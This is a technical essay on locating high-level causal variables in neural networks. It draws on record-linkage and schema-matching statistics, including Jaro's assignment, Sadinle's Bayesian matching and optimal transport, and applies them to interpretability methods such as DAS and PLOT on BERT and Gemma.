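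Calibration is attractive because it measures the errors without assuming independence. Belin used matches that clerks had checked in Los Angeles to predict the error rate in St. Louis. At one cutoff, the prediction was 1.96% and the true rate was 1.91%. Predicting Los Angeles from St. Louis worked less well, giving 4.5% when the true rate was 1.3%. Winkler found that the best values of m and u differed considerably even between a city and its suburbs. Two networks could easily differ more, so an m measured on small planted transformers may not apply to a large language model.

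### Overlapping and selected sites

Candidate sites can also depend on one another. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) describes the equivalent problem for records. If record A1 has the same surname as B1 and B2, and A2 has the same surname as B1, then A2 must also agree with B2. Two subspaces that share most of their directions will tend to pass or fail together, so several neighboring sites that pass are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent sites. The neighboring sites may also all contain the right directions, in which case "exactly one right site" describes the candidates poorly. A researcher could group heavily overlapping sites and treat each group as one candidate.

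The last problem, that researchers often choose a site because of its score, has no good counterpart in record linkage. Even without any training, the best of many candidates can look good by luck. In the example, the chance that at least one of the 47 wrong sites passes all three tests is about 43%, if the sites are independent. DAS also adjusts the site itself to raise its score, so a u measured on random subspaces doesn't apply to the adjusted site.

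Using separate data to train, choose and test an alignment helps with part of this. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic problems. It trained the alignment on 1,024 pairs, chose among three runs with another 256, froze the result and tested it on 64 new pairs. The swaps produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another, so the search had not found a usable site.

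Testing on new pairs can't expose every false match, because a learned direction may work on them through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 1,103 cases in which swapping a DAS direction had a larger effect than swapping the network's whole state at the same place. In 317 of them, both swaps gave the right answer on every test pair, so accuracy alone couldn't reveal the difference. A comparison vector for learned sites should therefore include the size of the effect as well as accuracy.

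A researcher can estimate u for a learned site by repeating the search on networks that lack the variable, as in the earlier test with random copies, and counting how many of the winners pass. The prior must also change. If the search over 48 locations returns one winner, that winner counts as a single candidate, and its prior is the probability that the search finds the right site. The researcher can estimate this probability with planted networks, although a search that works on a six-layer transformer may fail on a much larger model.

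## Matching whole files and whole tables at once

The Fellegi–Sunter rule classifies each pair of records separately, so it can link two records in one file to the same record in the other. If neither file contains duplicates, at least one of those links is wrong. A researcher who assigns several variables to sites can run into the same conflict. Methods that choose all the links together avoid it and also let evidence about one variable affect the match chosen for another.

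### Jaro's assignment step

Suppose a causal model has two variables, Z1 and Z2, and a researcher has two candidate sites, s1 and s2. The table gives invented likelihood ratios for the four variable-site pairs.

| | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 60 | 50 |
| Z2 | 40 | 5 |

Both variables have their highest ratio at s1, but if a site can carry only one variable, one of them has to be matched to s2. Moving Z1 to s2 lowers its ratio only from 60 to 50, while moving Z2 lowers its ratio from 40 to 5. If the evidence for each pair is independent, the weight of a whole matching is the product of its ratios. The crossed matching (Z1–s2 and Z2–s1) has a weight of 50 × 40 = 2,000, and the straight one (Z1–s1 and Z2–s2) has a weight of 60 × 5 = 300. A researcher who accepted the best single pair first would choose the straight matching, because 60 is the highest ratio in the table.

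Jaro added this step to record linkage in 1989. Sadinle, Hall and Fienberg, in *Approaches to Multiple Record Linkage*, write it as an optimization problem. Let $w_{ab}$ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for records a and b, and let $y_{ab}$ be 1 if the procedure links them and 0 otherwise. The task is to find

$$\max_y \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,y_{ab} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a y_{ab} \le 1 \ \text{for each } b, \quad \sum_b y_{ab} \le 1 \ \text{for each } a.$$

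The logarithms turn the product of ratios into a sum, and the two constraints allow each record at most one partner. Two files of a thousand records each can be paired off completely in more than $10^{2500}$ ways, but efficient algorithms find the best matching without listing them all.

The best matching can still contain poor links, because it may pair two leftover records on weak evidence. The Fellegi–Sunter cutoffs then remove links with low weights. Sadinle and colleagues also warn that the matching step suits only files without internal duplicates.

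Contradictions can also arise among three files. Suppose record A matches B with a probability of 0.9, B matches C with 0.9, and A matches C with 0.3. If each pair is judged separately, A and B belong to the same person, and so do B and C, but A and C do not, which is impossible. Sadinle and colleagues propose one remedy: consider only the five consistent ways of grouping the three records, multiply the three pair probabilities for each, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The grouping in which all three records belong to the same person then gets a probability of 0.64. A researcher looking for the same variable in three training runs of a network could use the same calculation.

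### A probability for every matching

Jaro's step returns only one matching, not how close the runner-up was. In the example, it would choose the crossed matching whether the straight one had a weight of 300 or 1,999. In 2017, Sadinle published a Bayesian method that gives every one-to-one matching a probability. It multiplies each matching's prior probability by its weight and rescales the results to sum to 1.

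Two variables and two sites allow seven matchings, since either variable may have no site among the candidates. If all seven are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probabilities are as follows.

| Matching | Weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Z1–s2 and Z2–s1 | 2,000 | 0.81 |
| Z1–s1 and Z2–s2 | 300 | 0.12 |
| Z1–s1 only | 60 | 0.02 |
| Z1–s2 only | 50 | 0.02 |
| Z2–s1 only | 40 | 0.02 |
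| Z2–s2 only | 5 | 0.002 |
| No links | 1 | 0.0004 |

A uniform prior over matchings is a strong assumption for large files, even though it looks neutral. There are far more ways to link many records than to link few. With two files of a thousand people each, a matching drawn at random has about 969 links, so using this prior means assuming that the files overlap almost completely.

Sadinle's prior avoids this by treating the number of links separately. Each record in the second file has a partner with some unknown probability, which itself has a beta distribution. Once it is settled which records have partners, all ways of choosing the partners are equally likely. For files of $n_1$ and $n_2$ records, a matching with k links then has the prior probability

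$$P(\text{matching}) = \frac{(n_1-k)!}{n_1!} \cdot \frac{B(k+\alpha,\ n_2-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function and the user chooses α and β to reflect how much overlap to expect. If both are 1 and the second file is no larger than the first, every possible number of links is equally likely. In the example, this prior gives the crossed matching a posterior probability of 0.84 and the straight one 0.13, so the choice hardly matters there.

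For real files, a computer samples from the posterior. It starts with some matching and goes through the second file, randomly redrawing each record's link to a free record in the first file or leaving it unlinked, with better-supported options more likely. After each round, it draws new values of m and u that fit the current links. The share of rounds in which two records are linked estimates the probability that they match.

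Jaro's procedure estimates m and u before the assignment, as if the pairs were independent. Re-estimating them under the one-to-one rule should help with the household problem that Winkler found. Once a woman's record is linked to her own record in the other file, it can't also be linked to her husband's, so fewer couples should be mistaken for matches.

### Leaving a record undecided

As in Tepping's method, the user can turn the probabilities into decisions by assigning losses. Suppose missing a link and linking a record that has no partner each have a loss of 1. Linking a record to the wrong partner then has a loss of 2, because it makes both errors.

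With the uniform prior, Z1 belongs to s2 with probability 0.83, to s1 with probability 0.15, and to neither with probability 0.02. Linking Z1 to s2 has an expected loss of 2 × 0.15 + 0.02, or about 0.31, and linking Z2 to s1 has an expected loss of 0.29. If leaving a variable undecided has a loss of 0.5, both links should be made. If that loss is 0.1, both variables should stay undecided, even though the best matching is almost seven times as likely as the next.

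If the user doesn't allow undecided records, the rule under these losses is to link two records when their probability of matching exceeds 0.5. These links can't conflict, because every matching in the posterior is one-to-one, so two variables can't both have a probability above 0.5 of belonging to the same site.

Sadinle used the method to merge two lists of people killed in El Salvador's civil war. In *Causal Record Linkage*, Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026) ran it on data from a US study of women's health, for which the true matches were known. One file had 1,393 records and the other 1,836, and 1,194 women appeared in both. They linked the records using ethnicity, age, height, body mass index and part of an identification number.

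| | False links, as a share of all links | True links found, out of 1,194 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on every field | 30% | about 600 |
| Sadinle's method, links with a score above 0.82 | 10% | about 450 |

The figures for Sadinle's method are averages over 100 runs. At this cutoff, the method made far fewer false links than exact agreement but missed more than half of the true ones. With a lower cutoff, it would have found more true links but also made more false ones.

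### When two variables share a site

In the example with two variables, much of the 0.81 confidence comes from the one-to-one rule, an assumption that none of the tests checked. Without this rule, both variables could belong to s1, and that assignment has a weight of 60 × 40 = 2,400, more than the crossed matching. If the nine assignments this allows are equally likely beforehand, "both in s1" has a posterior probability of 0.47 and the crossed matching has 0.39.

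The rule can fail because a network need not keep its variables apart. In BERT, one subspace fitted both the entailment relation and the pair of words that determines it. The definition of an alignment seems to justify the rule by requiring a separate cell for each variable, but that only restricts what counts as an alignment. The rule can also fail in the other direction, when one variable has several sites. *Correspondences as Decisions* doesn't impose it on columns, and a transport plan relaxes it because the plan can divide a variable's weight among several sites.

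A researcher can test whether two variables share a site, in the example by replacing s1's value with its value from a source input where Z1 differs but Z2 is the same. If s1 carries only Z2, the output should stay the same. If it carries both variables, the output should change as the causal model predicts for a change in Z1. This works only if Z1 can change while Z2 stays fixed. In BERT's task, the words can change without changing the relation, but the relation can't change unless the words do, so a researcher can run only the test that changes the words and keeps the relation fixed.

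Fitting two variables together clearly helps when the causal model needs to set them independently. A researcher can swap both sites at once, each from its own source, and check combinations of values that neither source contains. This would be impossible if both variables were in s1, because a single swap would bring in both values from the same source. The DAS search for both equality variables gave each its own coordinates, so their sites could not overlap. Its perfect score on a test that swaps both sites is better evidence than two perfect scores from separate searches, which might have found the same subspace twice.

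Joint fitting can also spread a mistake about one variable to another. The evidence for Z1 alone slightly favors s1, but the procedure matches Z1 to s2, only because the pair Z2–s2 has such a low ratio. If that ratio were above 33 instead of 5, the procedure would choose the straight matching. A researcher who reports s2 as the site for Z1 should therefore also report that the result depends on a test of Z2.

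### Matching columns by their dependence on one another

Jaro and Sadinle start from a score for each pair. No such score is available when, for example, two hospitals use different codes for everything and give their columns names like "c1" and "c2". Kang and Naughton (2003), in *On Schema Matching with Opaque Column Names and Data Values*, showed that one can still compare how the columns within each table depend on one another.

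They measure dependence by mutual information, which for columns X and Y is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The mutual information of two columns is 0 if they are independent and grows as one column becomes more informative about the other. The mutual information of a column with itself is its entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. Both quantities depend only on how often each value occurs and how often values occur together, so replacing "red" with 7 and "blue" with 3 throughout a column changes neither.

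Kang and Naughton draw a graph for each table, with columns as nodes and mutual information as the strength of the connections, and then look for the assignment of columns that makes the two graphs most alike. *Deep Learning to Jointly Schema Match, Impute, and Transform Databases* (2022) describes a filtering step in between, which discards pairs of columns whose entropies are too different. If M and M′ are the two tables' matrices of mutual information, one way to score an assignment π is to add up the squared differences,

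$$D(\pi) = \sum_{i,j} \left(M_{ij} - M'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2,$$

and choose the assignment with the lowest total. As in Jaro's step, no column can be matched alone, because its score depends on where the other columns go. Kang and Naughton present the technique as an addition to other schema-matching methods, and it makes sense to use names and values as well when they are informative.

### Symmetry

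A pattern of dependence can fit in more than one way. In an invented example, a hospital records each patient's age and the pressure in each eye.

| Mutual information, in bits | Left eye | Right eye | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Right eye | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Age | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

Suppose a second hospital's columns c1, c2 and c3 have the same matrix. Age must be c3, because age and c3 are the only columns with an entropy of 5. But the left eye can be c1 and the right eye c2, or the other way round, and both assignments have D = 0. In general, if some reordering σ of the columns leaves the matrix unchanged, so that $M_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)} = M_{ij}$ for every i and j, then applying σ before π never changes the score, so for every assignment at least one other fits equally well.

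Adding more patients won't resolve the tie, because it only makes the estimates of the same numbers more precise. The tie may not even be visible, since chance differences between samples will make one assignment score slightly better, and the algorithm will return it as the single best match. A simple check is to repeat the search on random halves of the data. If the matches for the left and right eye keep swapping while the match for age stays the same, only the match for age is worth reporting.

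Additional information helps only if it relates differently to the two columns. *Deep Learning to Jointly Schema Match, Impute, and Transform Databases* notes that Kang and Naughton's method keeps any known matches fixed from the start of the search. Knowing that c3 is age doesn't help, because age is related to both eyes in the same way. A known column for surgery on the left eye probably would help, because the surgery should depend more on the pressure in that eye. So would a list of patients who appear in both hospitals' files, because one could then compute the mutual information between "left eye" and c1 directly, provided the hospitals measured those patients at similar times.

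Symmetries in networks can be even harder to break. In hierarchical equality, suppose W = X in half of the inputs, Y = Z in half, and the two equalities are independent. Then $z_{WX}$, $z_{YZ}$ and the output are each 1 half the time, any two of them are independent, and any two determine the third, so their joint distribution stays the same however their names are exchanged. If a researcher could observe only three yes-or-no readings from the network, no statistic would show which was which, and all six assignments would tie.

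The researcher can break this tie by choosing the inputs. If W = X in 40% of them and Y = Z in 30%, the output is 1 in 54%. The entropies of these three variables are then 0.97, 0.88 and nearly 1.00 bits, so only one assignment fits. Interventions also break the tie, as the source (1, 2, 3, 3) did in the first example. The researcher needs interventions anyway, because a site can have the right pattern of dependence even if the network never uses that site.

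When the network itself is symmetric, as with the neurons u and v that hold the same bit, neither neuron is the single correct site, so the researcher should report the two together. The eye columns do have a correct assignment, but the evidence doesn't reveal it, so the researcher should report both possible assignments and say what information would decide between them.

### How wrong matches distort later estimates

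Researchers usually link files to study something else. Robach and colleagues consider a setting where one file records who received a treatment and the other records outcomes. If a false link gives a treated person the outcome of an untreated one, or vice versa, the treated and untreated groups look more alike than they are.

Let $q_1$ be the expected share of linked treated people who have an untreated person's outcome, and $q_0$ the expected share of linked untreated people who have a treated person's. Under the paper's assumptions, a simple comparison of the two groups' average outcomes gives, on average,

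$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau] = \tau\,(1 - q_1 - q_0),$$

where τ is the true average effect among the people linked. The main theorem replaces $q_1 + q_0$ with the expected share of links that are false. Its proof shows that this is the worst case if no more than half of the false links in each group cross between treated and untreated. With 10% false links, an effect of −18 would then shrink to −16.2. If every false link joined two people with the same treatment, the effect would not shrink on average.

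A stricter cutoff removes false links but creates a different bias, because people with unusual characteristics are easier to link confidently than people who resemble many others. If the treatment works differently for these unusual people, the estimate is wrong for everyone else. In the women's health data, the average effect of exercise on the hormone DHEA-S was about −18 when measured on the true links. At a cutoff of 0.82, the better estimators came within a few units of this. At 0.95, the sign reversed, with estimates around +15.

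Robach and colleagues can correct this selection in some cases. They fit a model of the outcome to the linked people and then average its predictions over everyone in the first file. In a simulation where only 3% of links were false, this reduced the average error from 1.26 to 0.10, because the relation between characteristics and outcomes was simple enough for the model to predict outcomes for the people who weren't linked. Reweighting the linked people to resemble the whole file was unreliable because some kinds of people were missing from the links altogether, and neither method repairs false links.

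The team recommends trying a range of cutoffs and tracking both the estimated share of false links and how far the linked people differ from the full file. If no cutoff keeps both acceptable, the study should be abandoned. Even a successful correction yields only a point estimate. The team offers no valid way to calculate the uncertainty from the whole process, and argues that the bootstrap, the usual method of resampling the data, fails here. A null result also doesn't show that the links are good. In these data, exercise had no effect on hip bone density, and true and false links gave similar estimates near zero.

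The same two biases can occur when a researcher uses matched sites to measure a variable's effect. Suppose the researcher matches a variable in 20 trained networks, and swapping the right site changes 80% of the answers while swapping a wrong one changes none. If four of the matches are wrong, the average measured effect falls to 64%. Keeping only the most confident matches may make the average too high, because sites with large effects are easier to find, so networks in which the variable matters little would drop out.

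However, wrong sites are often more harmful than false links. DAS selects sites by their effect, so a wrong site may change the answer at least as often as the right one. The shrinkage formula then gets the direction of the error wrong. To find out which error is more likely, the researcher would have to run the same search on networks with planted variables and compare the effects at the chosen and planted sites.

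## Matching variables to sites by optimal transport

Jaro's assignment step gives each variable at most one site, so it can't represent a variable that is spread over several neurons. Optimal transport lets a variable divide its weight among many sites. Chang and colleagues use it in PLOT, a method that compares all the high-level variables with all the candidate sites at once and needs no gradient descent. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, had already used optimal transport to learn maps between two explicit causal models, whereas in PLOT one of the two models is a neural network.

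### Effect signatures

PLOT describes each variable and each site by how swapping it changes the output. For every pair of base and source inputs, the researcher sets the variable to its source value in the causal model and records the change in the output. The researcher also swaps the site in the network and records the change in the output probabilities. The list of changes over all pairs is the effect signature of that variable or site.

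In hierarchical equality, for example, the base (1, 1, 2, 2) has an output of 1. The table shows how the causal model's output changes for four sources.

| Source | Change after swapping $z_{WX}$ | Change after swapping $z_{YZ}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 4, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 4, 5) | 0 | −1 |
| (3, 4, 5, 5) | −1 | 0 |
| (3, 4, 5, 6) | −1 | −1 |

The signature of $z_{WX}$ is (0, 0, −1, −1), and the signature of $z_{YZ}$ is (0, −1, 0, −1). Suppose swapping a certain neuron lowers the probability of a 1 by 0.3 on the last two pairs and leaves it unchanged on the first two. The neuron's signature is (0, 0, −0.3, −0.3), which points in the same direction as the signature of $z_{WX}$. If the swap never flips the answer, the neuron's IIA is no higher than that of a neuron with no effect. Signatures can therefore detect partial copies and fragments that IIA misses when sites are swapped one at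 a time.

### The transport plan

Let $C_{ij}$ be the cost of matching variable i to site j, which is low when their signatures are similar. Each variable has a fixed amount of weight $a_i$ to give out, and each site has a fixed amount $b_j$ to receive, with both sets of amounts adding up to 1. A transport plan is a table of weights $P_{ij}$ with these row and column totals. PLOT looks for the plan that minimizes

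$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} - \varepsilon H(P),$$

where H is the entropy of the plan, which is highest when the weight is spread evenly, and ε sets how much the entropy counts. According to the textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), this problem has exactly one solution, and it has the form

$$P_{ij} = f_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, g_j.$$

Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the factors $f_i$ and $g_j$ by rescaling the rows to have the right totals, then the columns, and repeating until both are right. As ε grows, the plan approaches $a_i b_j$, which does not depend on the costs.

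The plan is only a table, so PLOT still has to turn it into an intervention.

1. For each variable, keep the K sites with the most weight.
2. Swap these sites together, with a strength λ that scales the size of the change.
3. Measure the IIA on a separate set of calibration pairs for many values of ε, K and λ, and keep the best combination.
4. Test the chosen intervention on new pairs.

In a large network, PLOT searches in stages. It first matches variables to whole layers, then uses calibration to choose among the layers with the most weight for each variable, and finally fits a new plan to smaller sites within the chosen layer. This saves time, but the second plan can't correct a wrong choice of layer or find a variable spread over several layers. Instead of fitting the second plan, a researcher can run DAS in the chosen layer, a method called PLOT-guided DAS.

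### Hierarchical equality and binary addition

For hierarchical equality, the candidate sites were the 48 hidden neurons of a network with three layers of 16. Over ten runs, PLOT had an average IIA of 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS. PLOT took 3.9 seconds, while DAS took 184 because it had to train a rotation for each of the 96 combinations of variable, layer and subspace size.

In the one run that Chang and colleagues show in detail, PLOT used six neurons for $z_{WX}$ and five for $z_{YZ}$, without any rotation. The best neuron alignment in the 2023 search scored only 0.60, but that search tested both variables together, while PLOT tests them separately. PLOT can also combine neurons from different layers and adjust the strength of the swap. Its success therefore doesn't show that the two variables have separate neurons.

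The second task is adding two four-bit numbers. A recurrent network reads one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest, and updates a state of 16 numbers after each pair. The variables are the three internal carries, and the natural site for each is the state just after the network reads the bits that produce it. The researchers tried dividing a state into smaller sites by the network's own coordinates and by principal components (PCA), the directions along which activations vary most.

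| Method | IIA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PLOT in one stage, own coordinates | 0.767 | 24.6 |
| PLOT in one stage, PCA | 0.900 | 24.7 |
| PLOT in two stages, own coordinates | 0.792 | 20.1 |
| PLOT in two stages, PCA | 0.936 | 20.4 |
| PLOT-guided DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 |
| Full DAS | 0.991 | 54.7 |

The choice of coordinates mattered much more than the number of stages. In the run shown in detail, the two-stage search found the natural state for every carry. With PCA, it needed only one or two dimensions per carry, compared with 8 to 16 in the network's own coordinates. PLOT-guided DAS matched full DAS because the first stage had already picked the right states, so DAS did not need to search the others.

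### Multiple-choice questions

The third experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers of 2,304 dimensions. A typical prompt states that a banana is yellow, asks for its color and lists four colors labeled A to D. The causal model first finds the position of the right color (the "answer pointer" variable) and then looks up the letter at that position. The source inputs reorder the colors, replace the letters with random ones, or do both. The experiment included only pairs where Gemma answered both prompts correctly.

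| Method | Answer pointer | Answer letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOT in one stage, own coordinates | 0.429 | 0.762 | 0.596 | 113 |
| PLOT in one stage, PCA | 0.764 | 0.912 | 0.838 | 125 |
| PLOT in two stages, own coordinates | 0.763 | 0.903 | 0.833 | 49 |
| PLOT in two stages, PCA | 0.764 | 0.958 | 0.861 | 68 |
| Learned mask, PCA | 0.770 | 0.944 | 0.857 | 15 |
| PLOT-guided DAS | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 25 |
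| Full DAS | 0.922 | 0.870 | 0.896 | 510 |

PLOT-guided DAS trains 20 rotations instead of the 520 in full DAS, and is about 20 times faster. It scores about four points lower than full DAS on the answer pointer and almost the same on the letter. The case for PLOT without DAS is weaker, because a learned mask over the principal components is about as accurate and more than four times faster. The direct PLOT search also allows intervention strengths of up to 30 on at most five sites, so some of its interventions may push activations far outside their natural range.

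The letter is the output of this causal model, so a perfect intervention on it makes the network give the source's answer. Swapping the whole of layer 24 does this in 97% to 99% of cases. This high score shows that the final answer is available by that layer, but not that the network has a separate variable for the letter.

Accuracies from the three experiments are also on different scales. Chang and colleagues score sensitive and invariant pairs separately, whereas earlier studies mixed them. In the first two experiments, they report the average of the two scores, so a useless site scores 0.50. The multiple-choice test contains only sensitive pairs, so a useless site scores 0. An IIA of about 0.77 is therefore poor for binary addition but fairly good for the answer pointer.

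Leaving out invariant pairs makes one mistake harder to detect. Suppose a site carries the answer letter, and a researcher mistakes it for the answer pointer. If the source reorders the colors but keeps the letters, swapping the letter gives the same answer as swapping the pointer, so the site passes. If the source changes only the letters, the pointer stays the same and the answer should too, but swapping the site's contents would change it. The test for the pointer leaves out these pairs, but it includes pairs that change both the order and the letters, which also expose the mistake.

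*PLOT-DAS*, a submission to Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark, tried PLOT-guided DAS on more of the benchmark's tasks. It trained rotations at two to six sites per task instead of 72. Its scores were within DAS's normal variation between runs on 5 of the 11 combinations of task, model and variable that it scored by IIA. On the others, the choice of sites was often a weakness, especially for variables with many possible values, such as the country a city is in. One apparent success, a score of 0.999 for the answer to a science question, came from a site that PLOT hadn't chosen. The benchmark's software had swapped the entire state at the last token of the last layer, while the trained rotations scored between 0.04 and 0.79.

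### When every layer must receive weight

Ordinary transport requires every site to receive its full share of weight, even if the site is unrelated to any variable. Chang and colleagues tested how this affects the choice of layer in Gemma. For each variable, they took the six layers with the most weight, swapped each in full, and kept the layer with the highest accuracy. They then repeated the search with a version of transport that lets layers stay unmatched. The table shows the results for the answer pointer.

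| Seed | Every layer must receive weight | Layers may stay unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | layer 6, accuracy 0.000 | layer 17, accuracy 0.765 |
| 1 | layer 6, accuracy 0.000 | layer 17, accuracy 0.775 |
| 2 | layer 6, accuracy 0.000 | layer 17, accuracy 0.770 |
| 3 | layer 6, accuracy 0.000 | layer 19, accuracy 0.695 |
| 4 | layer 6, accuracy 0.000 | layer 19, accuracy 0.685 |

Since the reported layer is the best of six, all six must have scored 0.000. Every calibration pair changes the answer pointer, so a layer with no effect on the answer would get this score. Forced matching chose the same layer in every run, while the better method switched between two layers, so a researcher who judged matches by their stability across seeds would have chosen the wrong match.

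For the answer letter, forcing did no harm. Both versions chose layer 24 in every run.

Chang and colleagues attribute the failure to having only two variables to cover 26 layers. If the layers have equal shares, each variable has to fill the equivalent of 13 layers. The formula for the plan shows why this can put useless layers at the top. For two variables and a layer j, the factor $g_j$ cancels from the ratio of the weights:

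$$\frac{P_{1j}}{P_{2j}} = \frac{f_1}{f_2}\, e^{(C_{2j}-C_{1j})/\varepsilon}.$$

The two weights must also add up to the layer's fixed share, so how much of a layer goes to variable 1 depends only on how much better the layer fits variable 1 than variable 2. Suppose one layer has a cost of 0.2 for the pointer and 0.3 for the letter, and another has costs of 0.9 and 1.5. The second layer fits both variables badly, but it receives more weight from the pointer because its costs differ by 0.6, while the first layer's differ by 0.1.

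Something like this may have happened in Gemma. When the source changes only the letters, swapping the pointer should leave the answer unchanged, while swapping the letter should change it. A layer with no effect on the answer therefore behaves more like the pointer than the letter, and forced matching has to assign it to one of them.

### Letting sites stay unmatched

Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed totals with a penalty for departing from them. Chizat, Peyré and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems*, showed that a generalization of Sinkhorn's rescaling still solves the problem quickly. PLOT relaxes only the totals for the sites and minimizes

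$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} - \varepsilon H(P) + \rho\, \mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, b),$$

where $c_j$ is the weight that site j actually receives, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far these totals are from the prescribed ones. A small ρ makes it cheap to leave a site almost empty.

*OptiMAG* (2026), which uses the same penalty to align the structure of a graph with the meaning of its nodes, gives an approximation of the penalty's effect. An item with a matching cost of c keeps a share of its weight proportional to $e^{-c/\rho}$. Relative to the share kept by an item that fits perfectly, this is about 90% at a matching cost of ρ/10, 37% at ρ, and 5% at 3ρ.

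With this penalty, the share never quite reaches zero, so being unmatched is a matter of degree. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) compares several penalties and finds that KL rescales the weights smoothly, while total variation selects more sharply. A total variation penalty might suit a researcher who wants a definite list of unmatched sites.

PLOT doesn't let a variable stay unmatched. Even if the network never computes a variable, its row has to add up to the full amount, so some sites will receive that weight. *SuperGlue* (Sarlin, DeTone and colleagues, 2019) matches points in two pictures of the same scene and lets points in either picture stay unmatched, since an object may hide a point in one of them. It adds a "dustbin" row and column to the table for points that fit nothing. Possible matches compete with a dustbin score, a number that the system learns from pictures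 with known matches.

A researcher studying a language model rarely has known matches to learn from. PLOT chooses ρ from four values by calibration accuracy, which helps it find good sites but doesn't reveal when a variable has none. Researchers can guard against this by setting a minimum accuracy before the search and reporting a variable as unmatched if its best intervention scores below that minimum. Networks with planted variables could help to set the minimum, particularly if some of them lack the variable in question.

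### Simpler ways to compute the weights

Chang and colleagues also replaced transport with two simpler rules in the two-stage search on Gemma. One compares signatures by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. The other skips signatures and uses each site's IIA on the fitting pairs. Both convert each variable's scores into weights separately, so variables don't compete for sites and no site has to receive a fixed amount of weight.

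They also tried two kinds of signature. The default averages the change in each letter's score over pairs of the same type. The alternative records only how strongly the output changed for each pair.

| Rule | Signature | IIA | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced transport | Default | 0.833 | 49 |
| Cosine similarity | Default | 0.800 | 16 |
| Unbalanced transport | Size of change | 0.862 | 41 |
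| Cosine similarity | Size of change | 0.831 | 17 |
| Direct IIA | None | 0.853 | 24 |

Transport does slightly better than cosine similarity with either signature, but the gap is only about three points over five runs, with standard deviations of two to five points. Direct IIA scores higher than transport with the default signature and takes half as long, though it has the advantage of using the same measure as the final test, on different pairs. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that matching the variables jointly improves accuracy. Competition between variables might matter more in a causal model with many variables, but this experiment can't test that because it has only two.

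The signature can matter far more than the matching rule. When PLOT searched small sites in all layers at once, recording only the size of the change in output reduced the average IIA from 0.596 to 0.009 in the network's own coordinates and from 0.838 to 0.484 with PCA. This is probably because a swap can change the output strongly without producing the right answer, and the size alone doesn't show whether the answer is right. In the two-stage search, however, the same signature gave the best results, so the best choice of signature depends on how the search uses it.

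### Averages that hide the difference between variables

Averaging makes signatures shorter, but it can remove the information that distinguishes two variables. In the symmetric inputs to hierarchical equality from earlier, each equality holds half the time, independently of the other. A researcher draws bases and sources at random and averages the change in output over all pairs.

Swapping $z_{WX}$ changes its value in half the pairs, and each change flips the output. Half of those flips go from 0 to 1 and half from 1 to 0, so the average change is 0. The same is true of $z_{YZ}$, so both variables have the same averaged signature as a site that has no effect on the output. Their pair-by-pair signatures in the earlier table, (0, 0, −1, −1) and (0, −1, 0, −1), are different, although each averages −0.5 for that base.

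Transport can't recover information that the averaging removed. If two variables have identical signatures, their costs are identical at every site, and if they also have the same weight, their rows in the transport plan are identical too. More pairs won't help, because they only bring the averages closer to zero. Making W = X more common than Y = Z broke the earlier tie, but it doesn't help here, because increases and decreases still cancel as long as the equalities are independent and the bases and sources come from the same distribution.

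Sorting the pairs into groups before averaging may not stop the changes from canceling out. In the group where the source changes only $z_{WX}$, swapping $z_{WX}$ flips the output every time, but half the flips go in each direction, so the average is 0 again. Recording only whether the output changed would give 1 for $z_{WX}$ and 0 for $z_{YZ}$ in this group. Keeping every pair separate can also avoid the problem.

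Chang and colleagues keep the pairs separate in the hierarchical equality experiment, where each signature has 2,000 numbers, two for each of 1,000 pairs. In the other two experiments, they average within groups. Binary addition is less symmetric because only a quarter of the inputs produce a carry from the lowest bits, so changing that carry turns it on more often than off.

The multiple-choice task is closer to the problem case. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any position, reordering the colors moves it from A to B about as often as from B to A, so the changes largely cancel. PLOT then rescales the remainder to a standard length. The remainder can still be informative, because the signatures of the variable and the site come from the same pairs, and a good site should reproduce even the chance imbalances in those pairs. But the match then depends on which pairs happened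 to be sampled, and the three groups together contain only 200.

### What the weights mean

A weight of 0.9 in a transport plan doesn't mean that the match is 90% likely to be right, even though the plan looks like a table of probabilities. Sadinle's posterior probabilities come from a model of how often true and false matches produce each result, and transport has no such model. The weights in each row also add up to a fixed total even if none of the candidate sites is right.

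The entropy term alone spreads the weights. If one variable divides a weight of 1 between two sites with costs of 0 and 1, and neither site has a fixed share to fill, the site with cost 0 gets $e^{1/\varepsilon}$ times as much weight as the other. The split therefore depends on ε even when the evidence is the same.

| ε | Weight on the better site | Weight on the worse site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
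| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

PLOT sets ε to make the resulting intervention accurate, so its value does not measure how uncertain the match is. In hierarchical equality, values from about 0.002 to 0.03 gave a mean sensitivity near 0.996, and performance was worst around 8. Yet in the run shown in detail, calibration selected 2. A researcher who read the weights from that run as probabilities would have concluded that the match was much less certain than with an ε of 0.01, even though only ε had changed.

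The weights from the simpler rules are just as hard to interpret. With direct IIA, a site's weight is proportional to e raised to its accuracy. If one of 26 layers had a perfect score and the others scored 0, that layer would receive only about 10% of the weight. It would still rank first, which is enough for PLOT to include it among the layers it tests.

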